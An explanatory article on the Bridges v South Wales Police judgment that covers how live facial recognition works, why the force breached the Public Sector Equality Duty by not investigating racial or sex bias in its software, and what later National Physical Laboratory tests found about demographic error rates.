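# Bridges v South Wales Police: the Public Sector Equality Duty and bias in facial recognition

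## The South Wales trial and the legal claim

*R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) is a judgment of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales about police use of live facial recognition, which compares faces in a live camera feed with images of people the police are looking for. On 11 August 2020, three judges held unanimously that South Wales Police had breached the Public Sector Equality Duty, a statutory duty on public bodies to consider how their policies affect equality. The force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. Edward Bridges, the Cardiff man who brought the case, did not allege in court that the software was biased, and nobody proved that it was. He also won on separate privacy and data protection grounds.

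### How live facial recognition works

The police first compile a watchlist, a set of images of the people they want to find in a given deployment. South Wales Police took most of its images from its own custody photographs. For each face on the list, the software produces a template, a set of numbers representing measurements of the facial features. During the deployment, cameras on a van or a pole film everyone who comes within range. The software finds the faces in the footage, isolates each one, makes a template of it and compares that template with those on the watchlist.

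Each comparison produces a similarity score, and a higher score means the two images are more likely to show the same person. The software reports a possible match when the score exceeds a face-match threshold, which someone has to choose. A low threshold produces more false alerts about innocent passers-by, while a high one lets more people on the watchlist pass unnoticed. Haddon-Cave and Swift (2019), in *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD*, the judgment that went to appeal, noted that manufacturers generally suggest a threshold. Common targets for the false alarm rate are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 per cent, but most systems let the user pick any value. If the rate means a share of faces scanned, a crowd of 20,000 would set off about twenty false alerts at 0.1 per cent and probably none at 0.001 per cent.

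When a score passes the threshold, a police officer acting as system operator compares the two images. If the operator thinks they match, officers nearby may speak to the person and can use their ordinary powers to search or arrest; otherwise, nothing more happens. South Wales Police said these officers also make their own assessment before they step in. The software immediately deletes every template, along with the image of anyone who doesn't trigger an alert. The ordinary camera footage stays on file for 31 days.

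### The trial and the two Cardiff deployments

South Wales Police led the national testing of the technology, with grants from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2019) described the trial as one run "with a view to it being rolled out nationally". The force had a licence for NeoFace Watch, made by the Japanese company NEC, and used it in two ways. AFR Identify (AFR stands for automated facial recognition, the courts' term) compared still images of unknown suspects with about 500,000 custody pictures after an event. The case concerned only the other use, a live system called AFR Locate.

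The force deployed AFR Locate on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019, mostly at crowded events such as rugby internationals, pop concerts and an Elvis Presley festival. A deployment around the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff led to the first arrest from live facial recognition, of a wanted domestic violence offender. The stated intention each time was to process as many people as possible. The cameras scanned roughly 21,500 faces at one rugby match, 44,500 over a weekend event in Swansea, and perhaps 500,000 across the trial, though Haddon-Cave and Swift pointed out that some people may have been counted more than once.

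The force compared faces in the crowds with watchlists that usually held 400 to 800 people and could hold at most 2,000 images. The lists included people wanted on warrants, escaped prisoners, suspects, missing and vulnerable people, and people "simply of possible interest" for intelligence purposes. Suspects could be included however minor the suspected offence. Almost everyone whose face the system processed was under no suspicion.

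Bridges is a civil liberties campaigner. Rowe's *Facial recognition judgement* gives his age as 37 at the time of the appeal judgment. Liberty, a human rights organisation, acted as his solicitors. His complaint concerned the trial in general and two days in particular.

On 21 December 2017 the force parked a marked van in Queen Street, a busy Cardiff shopping street, and ran the system from 8 am to 4 pm. Its three watchlists held 919 people, more than usual: one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants, and 536 suspects, who were in effect everybody suspected of a crime in the force's area. The software reported ten possible matches, of which eight were correct and led to two arrests. The courts recorded that officers did not intervene in one of the two incorrect matches, which implies that they did in the other. Bridges said he passed within about ten feet of the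 van and saw no sign or warning before he was close to it.

On 27 March 2018 the cameras pointed at the entrance of Cardiff's Motorpoint Arena during a defence industry exhibition. In earlier years, protesters had caused criminal damage there and made two hoax bomb calls. The watchlists held six people arrested at the previous year's event, 347 people wanted on warrants and 161 suspects. The system produced one alert, which correctly identified a woman with a suspended prison sentence for a false bomb report. Officers told the event commander and took no further action. Bridges was at a protest outside, 25 to 30 metres from the van and at one point closer.

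Bridges was not on the watchlist on either day, so the system would have deleted his data at once if it had scanned him. By the time he sued, the force could not check whether the system had scanned him. It accepted his account so that the courts could rule on the legal questions. Both sides treated the case as a way to get guidance before other forces took up the technology.

### The equality duty and the ban on discrimination

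Section 149(1) of the *Equality Act 2010* requires a public authority, whenever it exercises its functions, to have "due regard" to the need to do three things:

- eliminate discrimination, harassment, victimisation and anything else the Act prohibits;
- advance equality of opportunity between those who have a given protected characteristic and everyone else;
- foster good relations between those groups.

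The protected characteristics are race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, and pregnancy and maternity. Only race and sex mattered in this case. Due regard means rigorous, open-minded consideration both before a policy starts and while it runs. The duty governs how an authority makes a decision, but the authority still chooses the outcome.

The duty grew out of the botched police investigation into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager killed by a group of white youths in London in 1993. A public inquiry into the investigation reported in 1999 and found "institutional racism". The official notes to the *Race Relations (Amendment) Act 2000* describe two gaps in how the law then applied to the police. The Race Relations Act 1976 did not cover every function of a public authority, and chief constables were not liable for discrimination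 by their officers, because police officers are legally office-holders, not employees. The inquiry recommended applying the "full force" of the legislation to all police officers.

Parliament went further in section 2 of the *Race Relations (Amendment) Act 2000*, which put a new section 71 into the 1976 Act to replace one that had applied only to local authorities. The new section required listed public bodies to have due regard to the need to end unlawful racial discrimination and to promote equal opportunity and good relations between racial groups. The *Race Relations (Amendment) Act 2000 Explanatory Notes* confirm that the list included the police. Hampshire Police Authority's briefing for its members, *Race Relations (Amendment) Act 2000* (2002), recorded that the Act came into force on 2 April 2001. Similar duties for disability and gender followed. According to the official notes to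 the *Equality Act 2010*, section 149 replaced all three duties with one that also covered age, religion or belief, and sexual orientation, and that covered gender reassignment in full.

The ban on discrimination is separate from the Public Sector Equality Duty, and the whole case depends on that distinction. The ban covers direct discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of their race, for example. It also covers indirect discrimination, which is applying the same practice to everyone when it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the authority cannot justify it. Scanning every passer-by with the same software could be indirect discrimination if the software wrongly flagged Black people more often than white people, but a claimant would first have to show that it did.

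A claimant under the equality duty doesn't have to prove that a policy harmed anyone. An authority can breach the duty if it never properly considered whether the policy might cause harm. Karon Monaghan, a barrister whose textbook the Court of Appeal quoted, described the race duty of 2000 as a move away from a "fault-based scheme", in which only those who had demonstrably committed an unlawful act were liable. The new duty required public bodies to examine their own practices without waiting for a victim to prove an unlawful act.

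Bridges's case was broader at first. Liberty's *Cardiff resident launches first UK legal challenge* (2018), published on 13 June as his lawyers wrote to the chief constable threatening to sue, stated without qualification that the technology discriminates against women and people from ethnic minorities, and referred to studies of misidentification. The claim he filed that October instead alleged a breach of the equality duty. The Court of Appeal noted that he made no claim under the ban on discrimination and did not say the force's software had a discriminatory effect.

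Bridges probably relied on the equality duty rather than claiming discrimination because he lacked evidence. His expert witness, Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, could say that bias was a feature of common facial recognition systems, but he could not say whether this one was biased because NEC would not disclose its training data, the face images from which the software had learned to compare faces. A discrimination claim would probably have failed for that reason alone. The missing evidence helped his claim under the equality duty, because he was complaining that the force did not have it either.

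### The Divisional Court

The force first sought money for the trial in January 2017, and by April it had the funding and an agreement with NEC. On 13 April it completed an equality impact assessment, a document in which an authority records how a policy may affect protected groups. The heading was "Initial Assessment", but the force never produced another. Bridges's lawyers argued that the document dealt only with direct discrimination and ignored the possibility that the software might make more mistakes with the faces of women or people from ethnic minorities.

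The Divisional Court, a sitting of the High Court with more than one judge, heard the claim as a judicial review, which tests whether a public body has acted lawfully. On 4 September 2019 the judges, Haddon-Cave and Swift, dismissed the claim on every ground. They found "an air of unreality" about the equality argument. They reasoned that in April 2017 the force neither knew nor ought to have known that the software might discriminate indirectly, and that more than two years later there was still no firm evidence that it did. Jain had said that without details of the training data, the force would struggle to confirm whether the software was biased, and the judges replied that "the opposite is, of course, also true".

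The judges gave weight to the fact that an officer always reviewed a possible match before anyone acted on it, which they called an important failsafe. They also took into account that Dominic Edgell, a member of the force's digital services division, had gone through the alerts from the first year or so and reported no sign of bias. They said the force might now wish to investigate further, but that the suggestion it should already have done more was "mere speculation". The Court of Appeal accepted that there was no evidence of bias in this particular software, but held that this did not answer the complaint, which in its view raised "a serious issue of public concern".

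### The appeal and the force's response

Bridges appealed on five grounds. He won on three of them, and the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) gives the reasons briefly:

1. **Allowed.** The trial interfered with his privacy, which Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects, in a way that was not "in accordance with the law", because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.
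2. **Rejected.** The interference was proportionate, since the potential benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was minor.
3. **Allowed.** The force's data protection impact assessment was deficient, because the force had written it on the footing that it was not infringing Article 8.
4. **Rejected.** The Divisional Court did not have to decide whether the force's policy document on sensitive data was adequate, as both deployments took place before the Data Protection Act 2018 came into force.
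5. **Allowed.** The force breached the equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to enquire whether the software had a racial or sex bias.

Ground 3 followed from Ground 1, but Ground 5 was independent of both. A police force with flawless rules on watchlists and locations could still have lost on Ground 5.

Bridges originally asked for damages too, but both sides later agreed that a declaration, a formal statement of the legal position, would be enough. They could not agree on the wording, and the judges chose the force's version. It states that the force did not comply with the equality duty before or during its use of the technology on the two days in question, "and on an ongoing basis". So the breach went beyond one inadequate form in April 2017 and was still going on when the court gave judgment.

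The force did not try to appeal. Liberty's *Legal Challenge* page said that the force now had to halt its trial, but *Ruling that AFR is unlawful 'not fatal' to future use* (Thompson, 2020) quoted the chief constable, Matt Jukes, as confident that this was "a judgment that we can work with". It also quoted his deputy, Jeremy Vaughan, as saying that nothing in the judgment "fundamentally undermines" the use of facial recognition to protect the public. Biometric Update's *Live biometric facial recognition use by South Wales Police ruled unlawful* reported that the force credited the technology with 61 arrests and said it was "completely committed" to developing it. On bias, Jukes said that the force had commissioned an academic analysis in 2019. The trial was about two years old by then. Rowe reported that the pandemic had interrupted the analysis but that work on it had resumed.

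## Why the police breached the equality duty

Bridges had narrowed his complaint about the equality duty by the time three appeal judges heard it in June 2020. His lawyers' written case, the *Appellant's Replacement Skeleton Argument* by Squires, Wills and Goulding (2020), challenged the equality impact assessment of April 2017. The force had to state on the form whether the system "could have a differential impact" by race or sex. It answered that the system could not, because the software does not define anyone's race or sex. This reason ruled out only direct discrimination, but the force relied on it to decide that it needed no full assessment.

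At the hearing, Bridges's barrister, Dan Squires, did not pursue this. He told the judges that he was focusing on the force's continuing failure to comply, and they decided the ground on that basis. The change probably helped him, because the Divisional Court's view that the force had no reason to suspect bias in April 2017 mattered much less if the duty continued throughout the force's trial of the technology. The declaration still covers the December 2017 deployment, so the force must have had a duty to look into bias by then.

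### From the principles to the breach

The Court of Appeal took its principles from *Bracking and Others v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, a 2013 case in which severely disabled people challenged a government decision. It emphasised six of them:

- An authority must fulfil the duty before and while it considers a policy.
- It must do so in substance, with rigour and an open mind, and not as a box-ticking exercise.
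- It cannot delegate the duty.
- The duty is a continuing one.
- If the authority lacks relevant material it must acquire it, which will often mean consulting the groups concerned.
- Once it has rigorously considered the effects on equality, it decides for itself how much weight to give them.

Neither side disputed any of this. The court decided the case on the principle about missing material, which is older than the equality duty. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* (Tomlinson, Meers and Somers-Joce, 2023) traces it to *Tameside*, a House of Lords decision from the 1970s in which Lord Diplock asked whether a minister had taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information" before deciding. Judges later read the same obligation into the equality duties in *Brown* (2008) and *Hurley and Moore* (2012), and the court in *Bracking* adopted it from those cases.

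Both sides also agreed that the duty concerns how a decision is made, not its outcome. The appeal judges said this did not make the duty less important. Good processes tend to produce better decisions, they said, and make authorities accountable whatever they decide. This duty also helps to reassure people, whatever their race or sex, that an authority has considered their interests. A policy can seem neutral to an authority and still disadvantage some groups, so the authority has to consider its effects in advance. If it lacks the facts to do so, it must take reasonable steps to find them, although the duty "does not require the impossible".

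Jain's evidence showed that facial recognition programs can sometimes be biased by race or sex. South Wales Police had never tried to satisfy itself that its own program, NeoFace, was free of unacceptable bias, "either directly or by way of independent verification". The judges therefore found that the force had breached the duty because it had not done all that it reasonably could. Their finding did not depend on whether NeoFace was in fact biased.

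The Divisional Court's main point, that there was no evidence against this particular software, failed for the same reason. The appeal judges said that relying on this lack of evidence was "to put the cart before the horse". Parliament created the duty so that authorities would not overlook information they ought to consider. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision-making*, object that the Divisional Court's approach let the government ignore a credible risk by not gathering evidence. It would also give authorities a reason not to test their software.

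### The human check and the trial

The Divisional Court had relied heavily on the officer who reviews every possible match. The safeguard is slightly stronger than that, since two people, at least one of them a police officer, must decide to act before anyone approaches a passer-by. The Court of Appeal still thought it insufficient. The judges considered the check irrelevant in principle, because it is part of what the force decided, while the duty concerns how the force made its decision. They also pointed out that people misidentify faces too. Judges in criminal trials have to warn juries about this, particularly where a witness had never seen the person before, and an operator comparing a passer-by with a custody photograph usually hasn't either. However good the operators were, the force learned nothing from their checks about whether the software was biased.

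That last reply is the strongest. The point of principle goes a little too far, because a force could test its software, find a modest bias and reasonably conclude that careful checking made it tolerable. The check would then be part of its thinking about equality. South Wales Police had not tested its software for bias, so it could not judge whether the check made any bias tolerable. There was also no expert evidence that the check would work. Haddon-Cave and Swift had noted that Jain offered no opinion either way. The software passes on only pairs of faces that it scores as similar, so operators presumably see harder comparisons than they would with random pairs.

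The Divisional Court had also said that keeping events under review was the right approach for a trial. The appeal judges held that this was wrong in law, because the duty is the same whether or not something is a trial. If anything, they said, it is more important to gather information before or during a trial.

The same court later upheld a traffic trial that began with large gaps in the evidence. In *Sheakh v Lambeth* (2022), which Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Appeal rejects public sector equality duty challenge* quotes at length, a severely disabled woman who depended on her car challenged three experimental schemes to restrict traffic in parts of a London borough. She argued that the council had ignored the effect on people like her. The council had only draft equality assessments and had not addressed the longer journeys that disabled people might face. But one purpose of the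 experiment was to find out what those effects were, and the judges held that the council could lawfully begin without knowing them.

They tied that conclusion to the facts of the case, which included urgent government guidance during the pandemic, and warned that a "rolling assessment" would not always be appropriate. The two decisions are broadly consistent, because Lambeth had identified the question and planned monitoring to answer it, while South Wales Police had run its system for three years without collecting anything that could show whether the software was biased. Edgell's review of past alerts could not show this either, because he could not know the race or sex of everyone the cameras had scanned without an alert and was not an expert in the software.

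### NEC's training data

The force's other defence relied on what NEC had said about its own product. Jain had raised the issue of bias in his first witness statement, in September 2018, saying that the accuracy of facial recognition software depends heavily on its training data. If the balance of people in the data is wrong, the software may produce too many false alerts for one group, or miss too many true matches. Jain said that anyone checking a system for bias would need to know at least how many men and women were in the training data and which races it included, information the force did not appear to have.

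Paul Roberts, head of facial recognition at an NEC subsidiary, replied that November. He said that Jain had described facial recognition software in general and that the description was not fully accurate for NeoFace. NEC trained the algorithm in laboratories and released a new version about once a year, and the software did no further learning once a customer had it. Roberts would not release the precise make-up, scale and sources of the training data because they were commercially sensitive. He did say that the data included about as many women as men, and that NEC had taken great care to gather faces from different parts of the world, covering a "wide spectrum" of ethnicities. Biometric Update's *NEC tells UK court facial biometrics not scraped from internet*, a trade press report on the appeal, adds that the company denied taking facial images from the internet.

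Jain answered in January 2019 that this was not enough to show that the algorithm was unbiased. Someone would have to evaluate the demographic composition of the training data thoroughly, and the force could not do that without the figures.

Roberts's assurances were weak. A dataset with equal numbers of men and women can still contain very few Black women, and one with a "wide spectrum" of ethnicities may include very few people from some groups. Squires and colleagues quote Jain as saying that concerns about bias arise when the make-up of the training data does not match the population where the police use the system. Nobody had compared the worldwide mix of faces in the training data with the crowds in Cardiff, though such a mix may be sensible for a company with customers in many countries.

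The Court of Appeal did not decide which of the two men was right. Judicial review is poorly suited to resolving disputes between experts, especially on appeal, and the judges did not need to resolve this one because their question was what the force had done to inform itself. Even if Roberts's statement was entirely true, the force had not asked for it when deciding whether to use the software.

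The timing of the statement mattered because *Bracking*, as Squires and colleagues quote it, requires an authority to assess the risk before it adopts a policy and "not merely as a 'rearguard action'". The judges first observed that the force had obtained the statement in response to Bridges's claim, not to fulfil the duty. Roberts signed it about nineteen months after the force completed its equality assessment, and months after both deployments that Bridges complained about.

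Lateness was only part of the reason for the breach. The court also held that the duty is non-delegable, so the force could not treat the seller's general assurances as a substitute for satisfying itself. This answers an argument the force might have made, that if the duty continues, it complied from November 2018 onwards, once it had Roberts's answers. The court accepted that NEC's wish for secrecy "may be understandable", but held that secrecy did not enable the force to discharge its own duty. The force could have used other people's expertise, as the reference to "independent verification" plainly allows.

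### When a supplier refuses to disclose

The judges said an authority in this position could check the software itself or have someone independent verify it, but they didn't explain how. They seem to have accepted Jain's view that testing required the training data, since they wrote that NEC would not release the details "so that it could be tested". That was too pessimistic, because a tester can also run the software on known faces and count the errors. ITV News' *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023) reported that the force later resumed live facial recognition based on tests by the National Physical Laboratory.

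Other options follow from the court's reasoning, although the court did not spell them out. An authority could insist in its contract on access to the training data, in confidence if necessary. Squires and colleagues noted that South Wales Police did not appear to have done even that. An authority has far more leverage before it signs than during a lawsuit. It could also make the purchase conditional on an independent test, buy from a more open supplier, or decide not to use the technology. Megan Goulding, Liberty's solicitor in the case, concluded in her slides, *Bridges v South Wales Police*, that authorities must investigate bias when manufacturers refuse to help. She listed procurement and the publication of test results with a question mark, which is fair because the judgment imposes no rule on either.

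The law is less clear if an authority tries all of this and still cannot find out whether the software is biased. The duty does not require the impossible, which suggests that the authority could go ahead after a serious attempt, provided it took the remaining uncertainty into account. But the court gave no sign that a supplier's refusal could ever count in the authority's favour. The better reading is probably that an authority may proceed without an answer once it has exhausted the reasonable ways of getting one. Few authorities will be able to say they have done so if an independent laboratory can test the software.

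### Which risks an authority has to investigate

The court said that the duty's requirements depend on the context, which here included expert evidence that similar programs had shown bias. Maxwell and Tomlinson therefore read the case as requiring enquiry "at least where there is a credible risk" of discrimination. The court's wording does not require a police force to investigate every way in which a product might conceivably disadvantage a protected group, which would be impossible because all software has faults.

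They compare it with *Ewert v Canada* (2018), in which an Indigenous prisoner challenged psychological tests that the prison service used to predict reoffending. Psychologists had developed and validated the tests on mostly non-Indigenous people. The Supreme Court of Canada held that Ewert had to show "some reason" to doubt the tests' accuracy, but that long-standing concerns about cultural bias in tests of that type were enough. He did not have to find a fault in the particular tests. Bridges was in much the same position, because he had good evidence about facial recognition in general but none about NeoFace.

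A new kind of algorithm with no track record is a harder case. Maxwell and Tomlinson suggest that the courts might apply the same demanding standard to it or adjust the standard to the apparent risk, and they think the reasoning in *Bridges* arguably favours the demanding one. They have a point, since a claimant can hardly produce evidence about a type of system that nobody has studied. But the appeal judges did rely on Jain's evidence about other programs, and their reasoning against the force would have been much weaker without it. According to a note by the barristers' chambers 11KBW, the same court in *Sheakh* spoke of a duty of reasonable enquiry and of understanding "obvious" equality impacts, and it told courts not to examine an authority's assessment in an unduly legalistic way. This favours adjusting the standard to the risk.

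### Whether a duty about process has any force

A sceptic could say that the force lost on a formality, because under the last of the *Bracking* principles it could have tested NeoFace, found some bias, weighed it against the benefits and carried on. Ward Hadaway's *Social Housing Speed Read* also reports that in *Taylor v Slough* (2020), a case about a council tenant with bipolar disorder, the High Court confirmed that an authority can cure an earlier breach by complying later. The only remedy Bridges received was a declaration.

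The Conservative Party's *Public Services Test*, an undated policy paper, objects that people who sue under the supposedly procedural duty often want a court to quash the decision so that the authority has to reconsider its substance. It adds that there are no clear rules for when they will succeed. The complaint is partisan, but courts do have this power. The case note on *Durand Education Trust v Secretary of State for Education* (2020) records that a material breach of the duty can invalidate the decision itself. A court may withhold a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same anyway.

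The duty to enquire can also produce the evidence needed to enforce the ban on discrimination. A force that tests its software and finds that it wrongly flags Black people more often can no longer say it did not know. It would have to justify the disparity or risk a claim for indirect discrimination. The claimant could rely on the force's own results, but only if the force published them or a court ordered it to disclose them.

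### How much enquiry is enough

The Court of Appeal described the standard in two ways that, read literally, differ. When setting out the law, it said that an authority must take reasonable steps to make enquiries. In its conclusion, it said that the force had "not done all that they reasonably could". A force that commissions one good independent test when it could have afforded two has taken reasonable steps, but arguably it has not done everything it reasonably could.

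The difference matters because, under the case law that followed *Tameside*, the authority usually decides how to enquire and how thoroughly. A judge intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it had enough information. Lawyers call this the *Wednesbury* standard, after a 1940s case, and claimants find it hard to meet. Maxwell and Tomlinson thought that *Bridges* had adopted an "arguably more stringent test". Tomlinson and colleagues are more cautious in the 2023 article on data gaps. They discuss *Bridges* as an example of enquiry under the equality duty and treat *Wednesbury* as the test for such cases. They cite a 2021 High Court decision in which the judge, Lieven, said that a claimant could challenge a failure to enquire only on that basis. But she was refusing a migrants' charity permission to bring its claim, so her remarks are not strong authority against the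 Court of Appeal.

The cautious reading is more likely to be right. The appeal judges did not discuss the cases that leave the extent of enquiry to the authority, and they would be unlikely to displace a settled rule without mentioning it. The statute does not support a stricter test either. Section 149 requires "due regard", whereas the Canadian legislation in *Ewert* expressly required "all reasonable steps". The appeal judges did say that other police forces should satisfy themselves that "everything reasonable which could be done had been done", but they introduced this with the words "We would hope". That hope is not a rule of law, though police lawyers would be unwise to ignore it.

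South Wales Police would have lost on either wording, and probably under *Wednesbury* as well. It had evidence that this kind of software could be biased and had been scanning crowds for three years, but it had never properly tested the product or paid anyone else to do so. The judges did not have to say how much testing would have been enough.

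## How bias in facial recognition is measured, and what tests have found

The only figures on race and sex that South Wales Police could offer the courts came from Dominic Edgell's review of old alerts. He covered the deployments from just after the 2017 Champions League final to June 2018. The software raised 290 alerts in that time, of which 82 were correct and 208 were false. The Court of Appeal recorded how they divided:

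- 124 of the 188 alerts about men were false (66 per cent).
- 84 of the 102 alerts about women were false (82 per cent).
- 98.5 per cent of the false alerts concerned people Edgell classed as "white north European", as did 98 per cent of the correct ones.

The alerts do not support Edgell's conclusion that there was no bias. They also do not support a conclusion of bias against women or white people, though someone else could read the figures that way.

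### Why alerts alone cannot show bias

The measure that matters to a passer-by is the false positive identification rate, the share of people not on the watchlist whose scan still produces a match. For one group, this is the number of false alerts about its members divided by the number of its members who walked past and were not on the list. Edgell had the number of false alerts, but nobody had the number of passers-by, and the judges accepted that it could not be recovered because faces had been automatically deleted to protect privacy.

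Suppose, as an invented example, that the cameras scanned 100,000 people who were not on a watchlist, and that about 205 of the 208 false alerts were for white people and 3 were for everyone else.

| Share of the crowd that is not white | False positive rate, white people | False positive rate, everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 205 in 99,000 (0.21%) | 3 in 1,000 (0.3%) |
| 10% | 205 in 90,000 (0.23%) | 3 in 10,000 (0.03%) |

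Edgell's figures fit equally well with a crowd in which non-white people get false alerts almost one and a half times as often as white people, and with one in which white people get them more than seven times as often as non-white people.

Another problem with the figures for men and women, 66 and 82 per cent, is that they are shares of alerts, so they depend on how many people on the watchlist walked by. If the police are mostly looking for men, most of the correct alerts will be about men, and the few alerts about women will mostly be wrong even if the software is equally good with both. Women received about 40 per cent of all the false alerts. If they made up more than 40 per cent of the crowds, a woman was less likely than a man to set off a false alert.

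Who is on the watchlist also affects the false alerts. Facial recognition software mostly confuses people with others of the same sex and ethnicity, so a list of white men might produce almost no false alerts about Black women, even if the software was very bad at telling Black women apart. The judges also noted that a number of the false alerts about women matched mainly two people on the watchlists. NEC calls such a person a "lamb", someone whose features are so generic that they match far more often than other people's.

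Small counts are also a problem. With only three false alerts, one more or one fewer would change the rate by a third. Even if someone had counted the first crowd, the apparent bias against people who are not white could easily have been due to chance.

### Testing with people of known identity

A tester can supply a crowd by recruiting volunteers, recording their age, sex and ethnicity, and having them walk past the cameras a known number of times. The software processes the footage once with the volunteers off the watchlist, so that any match with them is false, and once with them on it, so that any failure to match them is a miss. The second run gives the true positive identification rate, the share of people on the watchlist whom the system correctly identifies.

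These tests require a working copy of the software but not the supplier's training data. Training data may help explain a bias, but counting errors is enough to detect one, so the software could be tested for bias without first settling the dispute between Jain and Roberts.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had been counting facial recognition errors on large collections of photographs for years before it published a major study of demographic differences in 2019, a few months after the Divisional Court dismissed Bridges's claim. *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells the technology, reports that NIST's testing has found that false positives can differ between groups by a factor of ten or a hundred. Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reports that differences remained in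 the September 2026 results for software that compares one photograph with another.

### NeoFace in 2022

The National Physical Laboratory won the contract to test NeoFace for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police at the end of 2021, more than four years after the Welsh trial began. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports that the laboratory recruited 405 people, mostly through agencies for acting extras, along with some police cadets. In the summer of 2022, the participants mingled with the crowds at five real deployments, four in central London and one in Queen Street, Cardiff, where Bridges said he had passed the police van in 2017. They scanned a barcode after each walk, recording about 4,000 walks in total.

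The laboratory later replayed the video through NeoFace V4, the version both forces were then using. It tested for false matches with a watchlist of about 178,000 custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. This was about twenty times the size of any list the police had used. False matches are rare, but each extra face on the list is another chance of one, so a very large list produces enough to study. The false positive rate rises roughly in proportion to the size of the list, so the results can be scaled down for smaller lists. At NeoFace's default threshold of 0.60, the rate of 0.30 per cent on the full list scales to about 1 in 6,000 for a list of 10,000 images, and about 1 in 60,000 for a list of 1,000, a size more typical of South Wales.

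The laboratory ran the software at five thresholds, and ran 0.60 a second time with looser settings for detecting faces:

| Face-match threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Asian people with a false match | Black people with a false match | White people with a false match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
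| 0.60, looser detection | 89% | 0.30% | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

Black volunteers made about 29 per cent of the walks, but at a threshold of 0.56 they were 22 of the 33 people with a false match. That difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. At 0.60, Mansfield found no significant difference by ethnicity, sex or age. He concluded that the software was equitable at thresholds of 0.60 and above, and recommended that the police use those settings where they could.

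The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence against bias because only seven people were falsely matched. At this threshold, the study would probably have missed even a threefold bias. If Black people were three times as likely as everyone else to get a false match, about four of the seven would be Black with this mix of volunteers, compared with two if there were no bias. A simple statistical test would count the excess as significant only if at least five were Black, which would happen about one time in three with a threefold bias.

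None of the seven was white, although white people made 45 per cent of the walks. If false matches fell evenly, this would happen by chance only about 1.5 per cent of the time. All seven were aged 21 to 30, which is even less likely to happen by chance. These calculations are rough, and making them after seeing the results makes any pattern look more surprising than it is. But Black and Asian people also had most of the false matches at the lower thresholds, where there were more to count. The most likely explanation is that the bias was still there at 0.60 and the test was too small to confirm it.

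A better argument for Mansfield's recommendation is that at a threshold of 0.60, false matches are so rare that even a large relative difference between groups affects few people. With a watchlist of 10,000 images that reflected London arrests, he estimated false positive rates at that threshold of about 1 in 4,300 for Black men, 1 in 4,700 for Black women, and below 1 in 10,000 for white people. At 0.56, the rate for Black women rose to 1 in 920.

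His estimates also show that changing the watchlist can reverse a disparity. At a threshold of 0.56, the false positive rate for white men with the London watchlist was 1 in 5,800, far lower than the rate for Black women. With a watchlist of 1,000 images that reflected South Wales arrests, white men had the highest rate, at 1 in 32,000, while the rate for Black women was below 1 in 100,000. These figures are approximate because they are based on few errors, but they show that a force cannot rely on another force's result without comparing their watchlists.

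The gap in missed matches was smaller. At a threshold of 0.60, with the looser detection settings, the software found 83 per cent of Black women who were on the list and 90 per cent of everyone else. The probability of a gap that large arising by chance was 5.1 per cent, just above the conventional cut-off of 5 per cent, so this result was also recorded as not statistically significant. The software did significantly worse with people under 21, but most of them were cadets who came on the busiest day, when taller people often hid shorter ones from the cameras.

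These results cannot show whether the software in Bridges's case was biased, because they come from V4, a later and much more accurate version. Mansfield cites earlier tests in which NeoFace found about 72 per cent of the people on the watchlist and gave false alerts for about 1 in 1,000 passers-by, with lists of 2,000 to 4,000 images. Scaled to a list of similar size, V4's false positive rate was roughly a twentieth of that. An improvement that large could have reduced or removed any bias in the 2017 software.

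### The Police National Database

The clearest evidence of bias in software that British police use concerns a different product, an algorithm made by Cognitec. Forces use it to search the Police National Database retrospectively, as South Wales Police searched its custody pictures with AFR Identify. The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm for *Facial Recognition Technologies* (October 2025), using photographs of the same volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images.

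If the person was in the database, the algorithm almost always ranked the right image first. The trouble came when the person was not there. At a threshold of 0.8, the share of these searches that still produced a match was:

- 0.04 per cent for white people;
- 4.0 per cent for Asian people;
- 5.5 per cent for Black people.

The gap between white people and the other two groups was highly significant, but the white figure probably rests on a single person, so the exact ratio means little. The average for Black people combines very different rates for women (9.9 per cent) and men (0.4 per cent). Results broken down only by ethnicity or only by sex would not have shown that Black women were worst affected.

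The results depended heavily on the threshold. At 0.7 the false positive rate for Black women was 71.6 per cent, while at 0.9 there were no false positives for anyone. The higher setting also missed more matches. Among people who were in the database, the software found 98 per cent of Asian people, 91 per cent of white people and 87 per cent of Black people, and these differences were also significant. Raising the threshold therefore removed the disparity in false positives but exposed one in missed matches. This is usually better for an innocent person, since a missed match does them no harm, but the police may see it differently if they are looking for a dangerous suspect or a missing child.

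In a live deployment, a false match can lead an officer to stop a passer-by. In a retrospective search, it can make someone whose picture is in the database a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. The false match does not harm the unknown person in the search image.

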